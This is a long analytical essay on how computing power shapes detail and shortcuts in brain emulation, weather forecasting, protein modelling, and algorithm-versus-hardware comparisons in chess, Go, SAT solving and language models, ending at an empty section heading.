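If limited computing power were the main reason modellers leave out detail, models of very small brains should include almost all of it. The adult fruit fly is a good test, because researchers have mapped the connections of its whole brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of that brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and that a real fly needs to start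 feeding.

Every neuron in the fly model is an integrate-and-fire unit with the same basic settings. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, calculate that a modern graphics processor could simulate a fly brain with five-compartment neurons. The researchers could have used more detailed neurons, but the wiring diagram doesn't include each neuron's electrical properties. The simplification is therefore weak evidence that faster hardware leads programmers to trade detail for speed. The model's detail came more from better microscopy and image analysis than from faster simulation.

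The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. If each is modelled as five compartments, updating them all in real time takes about a billion operations per second, which an ordinary desktop computer could do two decades ago. BAAIWorm, which a Beijing team published in 2024, uses multi-compartment models for 136 of the neurons and connects them to a simulated body that can crawl towards food. Its synapses have fixed strengths, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any individual worm.

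Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, yet a faithful emulation still doesn't exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a model that learned the worm's activity from data alone would need almost ten times as many recordings as researchers have.

### What simpler neurons lose

A good way to measure what a simulation loses by using simpler neurons is to build the same circuit at two levels of detail. Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute did this in 2020 for the mouse's primary visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons. One version had roughly 52,000 multi-compartment neurons at its centre and simple ones around them, while the other used point neurons throughout, with the same connections. After tuning, the two versions responded to visual stimuli with similar distributions of firing rates.

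A modeller studying firing rates could therefore use the faster version and lose little. But a firing rate is an average over time and doesn't capture the exact pattern of spikes. The multi-compartment neurons also had passive branches, which carried signals to the cell body but had no active channels. The comparison therefore left out some of the processes that most distinguish a branching neuron from a point neuron.

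In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London used a detailed model of a single neuron from a rat's cortex, with active branches. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the neuron model's output from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. Good predictions required a network of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. These receptors let nearby inputs on a branch reinforce each other, so the combined response can be much larger than the sum of the responses to each input alone.

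If a brain uses this ability, a model with point neurons loses much of what each cell computes. However, the network imitated a model and its inputs were artificial, so the result doesn't show how much of the complexity matters in a living animal. The result is compatible with Billeh and colleagues' finding, because a circuit can have the right average firing rates even if its individual cells compute much less than real ones.

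Useful compromises exist between modelling a neuron as a single point and modelling its full tree of branches. In 2020, Oren Amsalem and colleagues described a method that merges a neuron's branches into a few cylinders while preserving how strongly each synapse affects the cell body. Their simplified neurons ran 40 to 250 times faster, closely matched the voltage of the originals, and reproduced some of the computation in the branches. The modellers had the full detail and removed it to save time, as the shortcut claim requires, and they could measure the loss of accuracy.

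### Memory, communication and missing data

Faster processors have done less for brain simulation than their speed suggests, because a program also has to store the state of every synapse and move it to the processor. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the rate at which processors can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, over 20 years processing speed would grow about 59,000-fold, memory reading speed 110-fold and link capacity 29-fold.

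Memory has also lagged behind processing speed. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing speed of the Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory, so the newer machine has about an eightieth as much memory for each operation per second.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one of the latest graphics processors is fast enough to update the neurons in a mouse brain model in real time. But the model needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the processor has 288 gigabytes. Spreading the model over several chips provides enough memory, but the chips then have to exchange spikes at every step. In one detailed analysis that their report cites, memory speed and delays between processors were the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation studied, from point neurons to branching cells.

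Programmers can sometimes save memory by doing more arithmetic. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex ran a model of a macaque's visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synaptic weights on a single graphics processor, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model had previously required a supercomputer. At four bytes each, the weights alone would fill 97 gigabytes, about four times the card's memory. Like Izhikevich in 2005, Knight and Nowotny had the program regenerate the connections when needed instead of storing them. The method wouldn't work for a measured wiring diagram, which has to stay in memory.

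This changes which details take the most resources. A neuron with 300 compartments and four variables in each needs about 5 kilobytes of memory, while its 2,000 synapses, at 16 bytes each, need 32 kilobytes. Simplifying the cell therefore saves little memory, but making the synapses random and fixed, as in CerebroSim, saves a great deal. Processor speed still matters for very detailed cells. If the number of operations grows in proportion to the number of compartments, 86 billion neurons with 300 compartments each would need about 18 quintillion operations per second, eight times LineShine's reported speed. The earlier model of detail against size had a single limit on computing, but a brain modeller has separate limits on arithmetic, memory and communication, which have risen at very different rates.

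Zanichelli and colleagues regard missing data as a more fundamental limit than any of these. Researchers have imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, but have fully checked the computer's tracing of only about 2 percent of them. Checking a whole mouse brain at recent prices could cost more than $1 billion, while a leading supercomputer costs about $600 million. AI is lowering the price of checking quickly, and one new system reportedly speeds up the work 84-fold. But a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it, and datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare.

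For this reason the report recommends collecting complete data on worms, young zebrafish and flies first, and testing which details a faithful model needs.

### What a human emulation would cost to run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 NVIDIA H100 processors and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Its central estimate is 20,000 processors at $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year if run continuously. All these numbers are rough. Anthropic's Claude, working with the author, wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed calculations.

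The estimate assumes five-compartment neurons, synapses that can learn, and a program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive. About 5,000 processors could then do the arithmetic, but about 40,000 are needed for memory, because the state of the synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The post reduces this to 20,000 or 10,000 processors by assuming that programmers delete the weakest synapses, perhaps half or more of them. This would save memory by discarding detail, and nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still behave correctly afterwards.

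Such an emulation could run at up to about five times real time. Each processor would hold some 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, so at ten times real time it would have to finish in 10 microseconds, leaving no time to exchange spikes after the update. At 100 times real time it would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

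Collecting the data for a human brain emulation would cost more than running the emulation for a year. The post puts the cost of scanning one human brain at around $4 billion, using an improved microscope system that no one has yet built at that scale. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, gave a broader estimate of about a billion dollars for the first convincing mouse emulation, in the 2030s, and tens of billions for the first human one, by the late 2040s. Both depend on success with a smaller brain first, and he said that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later.

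## What weather and protein modellers did with faster machines

Brain modellers often lack the data to add detail, so it is hard to tell how much they leave out because of limited computing power. Weather and protein modellers have less of this problem. They know most of the equations, because physics describes both how air moves and heats up and the forces between a protein's atoms. They can also check their results. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in a laboratory.

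Weather and protein modelling therefore show how modellers use faster machines when they know which detail to add and can see whether it helped. Neuroscientists have no agreed equations for a whole brain and no daily test of a model's predictions. Finer grids may improve weather forecasts, but it doesn't follow that more compartments per neuron would improve a brain model.

### Finer grids

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells. It calculates how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell change over a short time step, then repeats the calculation from the new values. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued such forecasts since August 1979. *Fifty years of Earth system modelling at ECMWF*, a history by ECMWF, shows the distance between neighbouring grid points falling from 208 km to 9 km, roughly halving every eight years.

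| Year introduced | Grid spacing | Estimated computation per forecast (1979 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 208 km | 1 |
| 1985 | 125 km | 4.6 |
| 1991 | 63 km | 36 |
| 2000 | 39 km | 150 |
| 2006 | 25 km | 580 |
| 2010 | 16 km | 2,200 |
| 2016 | 9 km | 12,300 |

The last column counts only the effect of the finer grid. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points in each horizontal direction, so the grid has four times as many points. The time step must also be about halved, because the calculation can become unstable if air moves too far across the grid in one step. The amount of computation therefore increases eightfold, or more if the modeller also adds vertical levels. *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (2025) reports that the eightfold rule held for one global model down to a spacing of 1.3 km. Simulating a year at 2.6 km took about a million processor-hours.

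By the same rule, going from 9 km to 1 km would take 729 times as much computation. At the pace of improvement since 2020, supercomputers would need about 25 years to become that much faster. ECMWF has run its model at 0.7 km for research, but a daily forecast has to finish in time to be useful.

ECMWF has also increased the number of vertical levels from 15 to 137. Instead of a single forecast, it now runs an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts, whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. The finer grid and extra levels together multiply the work by about 113,000, and the ensemble multiplies it by a further 51. ECMWF also added an ocean, sea ice, waves and a more detailed land surface. The target, the Earth's atmosphere, stayed the same size, and most of the extra computing power went into detail, as the abundance claim predicts.

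The modellers also took shortcuts, and used the savings from some of them to add detail. ECMWF still assumes in its routine forecasts that the pressure at each height exactly balances the weight of the air above, which simplifies the equations for vertical motion. Wedi and Düben (2017), in *Extreme scaling for global weather forecasts at O(1km) horizontal resolution*, reported significant savings from storing selected numbers with about half as many digits. In 2021 ECMWF switched its forecasts to the shorter numbers and used the saving to raise its ensemble from 91 vertical levels to 137.

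Finer grids helped. ECMWF's 2016 step from a 16 km grid to a 9 km grid, together with other changes made at the same time, extended useful forecasts by up to half a day, according to its *New forecast model cycle brings highest-ever resolution*. An experimental version with a 4.4 km grid still scores better than the 9 km model. But forecasts also improved without a finer grid. In November 2024, an upgrade that kept the 9 km grid improved ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011. It changed how the system uses temperature measurements and represents uncertainty in the model.

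### Learned forecasts

In 2025 ECMWF began running the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its physical model. AIFS is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and calculates the state six hours ahead. It then uses its output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The physical model, on its 9 km grid, moves forward 7.5 minutes at a time, so it needs 48 steps to cover six hours. AIFS skips the states in between and does not solve the equations of motion.

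*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained first on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, using the years 1979 to 2022, to reduce the squared error of its six-hour predictions. The team then trained it on chains of its own predictions, gradually lengthening them from six hours to 72. Training took about three days, and the trained model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

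Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS forecasts several days ahead typically have errors 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physical model's for most measures of the weather, both near the ground and higher up. AIFS forecasts rain as accurately as the physical model does with half a day to a day less lead time. It also predicts the position of tropical cyclones better, but tends to underestimate their strength. The evidence on wind is mixed. ECMWF's technical advisers found AIFS better, especially over Europe, while *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles at 9,246 weather stations and found the physical one clearly better before statistical correction.

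ECMWF says the ensemble version of AIFS produces forecasts more than ten times faster than its physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Much of that saving may come from less detail. AIFS has a grid spacing of about 31 km and, in its first operational versions, 13 levels in the upper air. If a physical model's computation grows with the cube of its horizontal resolution and in proportion to its number of levels, reducing the model to the same resolution and levels as AIFS would cut its computation by a factor of about 430.

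American results suggest the same. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes learned models at the US weather agency, NOAA. One of them uses 0.3 percent of the computing resources of a physical model with a much finer grid. The learned ensemble uses 9 percent of the resources of a physical ensemble with the same grid spacing.

The learned models are still a remarkable advance because they lose so little accuracy by using a coarse grid. In 2006, ECMWF's physical model moved to a finer grid than AIFS uses today, yet AIFS now beats the physical model's 9 km version on most measures.

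The omissions do cause other errors. A physical model's equations can guarantee that it conserves mass, but a neural network has no such guarantee unless its designers add one. An early version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall, and sometimes predicted more convective rain (rain from rising warm air) than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative amounts into zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total. This also made the rain forecasts more accurate.

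A learned model can score well without representing the atmosphere's circulation correctly. In AIFS 1.1, air at the top of the atmosphere rose and sank too fast. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the 2026 version corrected the tropical circulation, but that the correction did not directly improve its scores. AIFS therefore counts as a simulation in the terms used for brain models.

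### What the learned models learned from

AIFS learned from ERA5, an archive produced partly by a detailed physical model. ECMWF combined past observations with short forecasts from that model, which filled the gaps between measurements in a physically consistent way. NOAA's learned models started from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which had also learned from ERA5. NOAA then trained them further on its own and ECMWF's analyses, which are similar estimates of the atmosphere's state.

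AIFS also needs such an analysis to start every forecast. When ECMWF tested the first version with analyses from an upgraded physical model, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 percent, according to Clare and colleagues. Training on data from the upgraded model restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

Some newer systems avoid physical models. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a regional system trained only on observations from satellites, radar, weather stations and balloons. Over the United States, it generally beat three physical models at forecasting temperature, wind and humidity up to 18 hours ahead, although one of them predicted temperature slightly better after 14 hours. Zhao and colleagues note that global systems trained only on observations still perform much worse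 than physical models. ECMWF now runs a global prototype of this kind every day, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). Learned forecasting may therefore eventually do without simulated data, but the first systems to overtake the best global physical models used it.

Designers of learned weather models are meanwhile putting detail back. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that predicts surface weather every hour on a grid of 0.1 degrees, about 11 km. Its predecessor used a 0.25-degree grid and six-hour steps. The new model also has a larger network and draws on records back to 1959. Its surface forecasts improved on its predecessor's by more on the fine grid than on a coarse set of points common to both, so the extra resolution accounts for part of the gain. In a six-week test in 2026, its upper-air errors were about 10 percent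 smaller than the latest AIFS ensemble's during the first week of each forecast.

### Anton and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Molecular dynamics programs simulate its motion by calculating the forces on every atom, moving each atom slightly and repeating. Chemical bonds vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second. These programs leave out the electrons and treat atoms roughly as charged balls joined by springs, because solving the quantum equations for a whole protein over that many steps would take far too long.

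D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, built a computer called Anton only for this calculation. Its first version, finished in 2008, had 512 specially designed chips. In 2010 David Shaw and colleagues used it to simulate a millisecond of a small protein's motion in water, about 100 times longer than earlier simulations with this much detail. The simulation took 400 billion steps of 2.5 femtoseconds each. A year later, the company's researchers simulated 12 small proteins folding by themselves into shapes close to those measured in laboratories.

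Shaw's team kept every atom and used its faster machine to simulate more time. That fits the abundance claim, but even the second Anton, from 2014, was too slow for proteins that take seconds or longer to fold. It could simulate about 85 microseconds a day for a system of roughly 24,000 atoms, so a millisecond would take 12 days and a full second 32 years. Extra chips help only up to a point, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

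AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating how the atoms move as it folds. The 2020 version searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are often close together in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures to calculate where each atom should be. In that year's main international test, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large.

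AlphaFold learned mainly from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, where biologists had been depositing laboratory measurements since 1971. The detail it depended on came from these experiments, and Anton's simulations played no part in its training. Faster molecular dynamics was therefore not necessary for AlphaFold in the way that physical weather models were for AIFS.

AlphaFold can predict the structure of a large protein in minutes or hours, even if the protein folds far too slowly for Anton to simulate, and DeepMind has published more than 200 million predicted structures. But a predicted structure doesn't show which part of the chain folded first, how long folding took or how often the finished protein changes shape. Molecular dynamics can show all of these, as well as how a drug molecule enters a protein, if the event is short enough to simulate and the assumed forces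 are accurate.

By 2025, learned models had begun to predict motion too. Microsoft's BioEmu can generate thousands of a protein's shapes in about an hour on one graphics processor. Its designers trained it on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, known structures, and laboratory measurements of stability. On proteins that had very long simulations or experiments to compare with, its estimates of the energy differences between shapes were accurate to about one kilocalorie per mole, which is close enough to tell common shapes from rare ones. But the shapes come in no order, so they don't show how quickly a protein changes from one to another.

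DeepJump, another 2025 model, does predict how a protein moves over time. Like AIFS, it takes long steps. Each covers a nanosecond or more, which would take molecular dynamics several hundred thousand steps. As in weather forecasting, the detailed simulations came first, and DeepJump too learned from them.

### Detail first, shortcut later

In both fields, modellers spent decades adding detail or simulating longer periods before learned shortcuts outperformed their simulations on some tasks. For most of that history, the evidence supports the abundance claim. Modellers are still adding detail, partly to help train the shortcuts. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) describes a new reconstruction of past weather with a 14 km grid, compared with 31 km for ERA5. ECMWF also expects physical models to become less important for daily forecasts and more important as sources of realistic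 training data.

The limits claim also has support, since a 1 km global forecast and a full second of protein folding both need far more computation than their fields have routinely had. The shortcut claim fits proteins better than weather. Nobody could simulate most proteins folding atom by atom, so predicting the final shape was the only practical option. ECMWF could already run 51 detailed forecasts four times a day, and it adopted AIFS because it was more accurate on many measures and needed less computation. The order of events is compatible with the timing claim, but the learned models needed large archives as well as fast processors, so we can't tell from it which of the two delayed them.

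Brain modellers have no archive comparable to ERA5 or the Protein Data Bank. They can train a network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron, but they have no detailed model of a whole brain that they trust enough to train a network on.

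## Tests that pair old and new programs with small and large machines

Running an old program on a new machine, and a new program on an old one, can show how much of a field's progress came from software and how much from hardware.

Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed such a test for chess. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The adapted software matters most for the timing claim. Suppose a new program matches the old one's results with a tenth of the computation on a small machine. If it also needs a tenth on a large machine, the gain doesn't depend on the hardware. If it needs only a hundredth there, part of the gain does, and anyone who had invented the program earlier, when machines were smaller, would have got less out of it.

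### Estimates from past records

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) worked mostly from competition results and published benchmarks. She estimated how much of the improvement faster hardware alone would have produced and attributed the rest to software.

Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64 percent. Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, where a stone is the unit of handicap given to a weaker player. Hardware seemed to account for about half of the progress in both games, though the chess estimates were very noisy.

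About half of the improvement in physics simulations also came from hardware. But Grace took these figures from a 2004 report that argued for more large-scale simulation, and she thought its examples were probably chosen to show fast progress. One example was the simulation of model spin systems, which physicists use to study magnetism. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers made it a thousand times faster, and better algorithms made it another ten million times faster.

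Records can mislead when hardware and software change at the same time. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the top rating jumped. Grace could tell that both changes had contributed only because other rating lists showed a large jump without a change of hardware.

The statistical study *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. Estimates like this may credit hardware with gains from software that programmers wrote to exploit it, and Christiano wanted to separate out those gains.

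### A planning problem solved 43 million times faster

The best-known comparison of hardware and software gains comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. Advisers to the US President used it in a December 2010 report, and the online discussion *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* quotes the passage. The benchmark was a production-planning problem for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan when the objective and all the constraints are linear. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, an improvement by a factor of 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

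These factors imply that the 1988 program would have taken about 30 days on the 2003 computer. Slides by Gurobi (2015), a maker of optimisation software, describe a test of this kind on what was probably the same problem. In November 2002 the testers ran the 1988 version of the solver CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor.

If the two gains were independent, the 2003 program would have taken about 17 hours on a 1988 computer. But the problem in Gurobi's slides has 1,584,000 variables, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 12.7 megabytes, more memory than most computers had in 1988. The factor of 43,000 therefore measures how much the algorithms helped on a modern machine, and is weak evidence of how useful they would have been on an old one.

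Grace also warned that Grötschel's example was very likely chosen for its large speed-up. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) gives averages for a later period. Hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became about nine times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer problems, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These averages hide wide variation. They also understate the progress in software, because the old programs could not solve many of the problems.

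### All four combinations

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested three old and three new satisfiability (SAT) solvers on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true, or proves that there are none. On each computer, every solver got the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each.

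| Average share of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new solvers gained about 20 percentage points over the old ones on the old computer and 55 on the new computer. This doesn't prove that the software gain depends on hardware, because the number of solved problems can jump even when the two speed-ups are independent. If many of the problems need about a thousand times the old solvers' speed on the old machine, a tenfold speed-up or a hundredfold speed-up alone will solve few of them, but the two together will solve most.

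Changes in the solvers' ranking are better evidence. The old solver Grasp solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and 76 on the 2019 one, while its rival siege went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

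They also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written several generations of them in a uniform style. His version of the method that dominated in the early 1990s solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, even though the new one was much faster. His version of the method that replaced it solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the newer method records a rule that stops the search from repeating the mistake.

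Knuth also wrote a preprocessor, which simplifies a formula before the search begins. Adding it to the older method cut the number of solved problems from six to four on the old computer but raised it from four to 45 on the new one. A programmer who tried this combination on these problems in 1999 would have had good reason to drop it.

### Chess programs on slower and faster machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern chess program would play on old hardware. Stockfish 8, from 2016, played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov with the computing power of a 1994 home computer. IBM had needed a machine with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke simulated old processors by limiting how many positions the program could examine and converting those limits into processor speeds. The program kept the same amount of memory throughout,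 so it may have played better than it would have on a real old computer.

At most, better software was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The advantage shrank on the slowest machines, which were comparable to 1980s home computers. Slow hardware was a bigger handicap for Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network. It needed roughly twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach about 3,000 Elo, and its larger networks might not run on old computers.

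Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes the reverse test, with Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, good home processors became about eight times as fast at running the program. The old version needed 32 times as much computing as the new one to play equally well, so software improved more than hardware.

An eightfold increase in speed raised the old version's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on one rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided the 189 points by each gap and concluded that hardware accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the progress. But both gaps appear to compare the versions at equal speed, so the total progress should be the gap plus the gain from hardware. Hardware's share is then between 23 and 33 percent. All the games were very fast, at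 30 seconds or less.

Older programs were harder to compare. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. According to a comment on the same post about a second attempt, software's contribution can't be expressed as a fixed percentage. Each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points than the one before, so software's share of the progress grows with the length of the period.

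### Why Go programs began to benefit from speed

A chess program can look several moves ahead and roughly judge the resulting positions by counting pieces. Faster hardware lets it search deeper, which usually improves its play. Go positions typically offer about 250 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead by brute force takes about 250 times as much work. An unfinished game of Go is also hard to judge, because the value of a group of stones depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may take dozens of moves to settle.

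The hand-coded Go programs gained little from faster processors. They used fixed rules to pick plausible moves and estimate who controlled each part of the board, so extra speed usually produced the same move sooner. Deeper searches didn't help much either, because they relied on the same faulty judgements.

Monte Carlo tree search avoids judging unfinished games. The program keeps a tree of the moves it has examined and repeatedly does the following:

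1. It follows the most promising line of moves to the edge of the tree.
2. It adds a new position there.
3. It plays a partly random game from that position to the end, where working out the winner is easy.
4. It uses the result to update the estimated winning rate of every move along the line.

Each of these random games is called a playout. If a move wins half its playouts, the standard error of its estimated winning rate after n playouts is 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 playouts and half a point for 10,000. More playouts also extend the tree along good lines of play, so well-chosen replies gradually replace random ones.

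In tests that Grace collected, doubling the number of playouts added something like 100 Elo points, enough for a program to win about 65 percent of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power. The gain per doubling is nearly constant over a short range but shrinks over a long one. The choice of program also mattered. MoGo, one of the best programs of 2008, needed only 64 playouts per move to match the weaker FatMan at 1,024.

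Neural networks later shifted much of the computing from play to training. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that the program KataGo reaches a strong amateur rank with a single playout per move on one processor core, a level older programs can't reach even on large clusters. Counting only the computing used during a game would make this look like purely a software gain, but training such a network on the computers of 20 years earlier would have been impractical. Christiano wanted his test to exclude knowledge that took more computing to produce than people could have afforded when the old program was new.

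### Old and new language models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied language models, which learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. An earlier study of published models had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the algorithms responsible.

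The tests measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old algorithm needs compute C and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). An algorithm is scale-dependent if this gain changes with C.

The largest change they studied was from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed set of numbers. A Transformer, a design from 2017, can use each earlier word directly.

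The researchers began with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a system at a time to see how much worse it got. They used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

- Rescaling the signals before each block of the network, instead of after it, gave a gain of 1.87.
- Replacing stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, a newer training method, gave 1.67.
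- A newer way to represent the order of words gave 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17.
- Different schedules for the size of the training steps made a difference of less than 5 percent.

Going from an LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted a 21.7-fold gain. For four changes to the Transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that ablations exaggerate the value of parts designed to work together. Similarly, a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so the swap would overstate how much engines had improved.

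Published estimates suggest that other improvements gave gains of about 2 times from mixture of experts (networks that use only some of their parts for each word), 3 times from better data and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these make about 76, far below 22,000.

### How the gain grows with scale

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They compared them by loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable, and the researchers put this minimum at 1.9. For the best models at each compute budget, the remaining loss closely followed

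loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

with C in FLOP. For LSTMs A was 39.7 and α was 0.067. For Transformers without the four later changes, A was 74.9 and α was 0.089. The larger exponent means that a Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer that used C:

LSTM compute / Transformer compute = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 · C^0.328

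The Transformer's measured advantage grows from a ratio of about 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 1,400 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for notable models in 2023. The design is the same at both budgets.

The four changes made since 2017, by contrast, bring a similar gain at any scale, because modern Transformers have an exponent of 0.093, close to the older version's 0.089. The choice between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent also made little difference to the exponent.

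### Model size against training data

Another scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words). In 2020 Jordan Hoffmann's predecessors in this work, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, recommended spending most of any increase in compute (C) on size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, in work known as Chinchilla, after their model. Later researchers traced the difference partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments.

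Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the Chinchilla team's formula for loss:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Its loss is 0.53 above the minimum of 1.69, mostly because it has too little data. The best split is 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens, which lowers the loss to 0.43 above the minimum. Using the best split, a model could match the loss under Kaplan's rule with 3.7 times less compute. The two rules give similar results at the budgets Kaplan's team tested, so the mistake was hard to see until models became larger.

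### Where the 88 percent comes from

In the current version of the paper, the gains at 2023 budgets multiply to about 3,360.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times, which is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,309 times. Because gains multiply, the paper uses logarithms to work out their shares. The base-10 logarithms of 1,309 and 3,360 are 3.12 and 3.53, so the two changes account for 3.12/3.53, or 88 percent, of the reconstructed gain.

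If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of new algorithms came from running a few algorithms with increasing compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law implies for ten years.

The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

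### Extrapolation and better data

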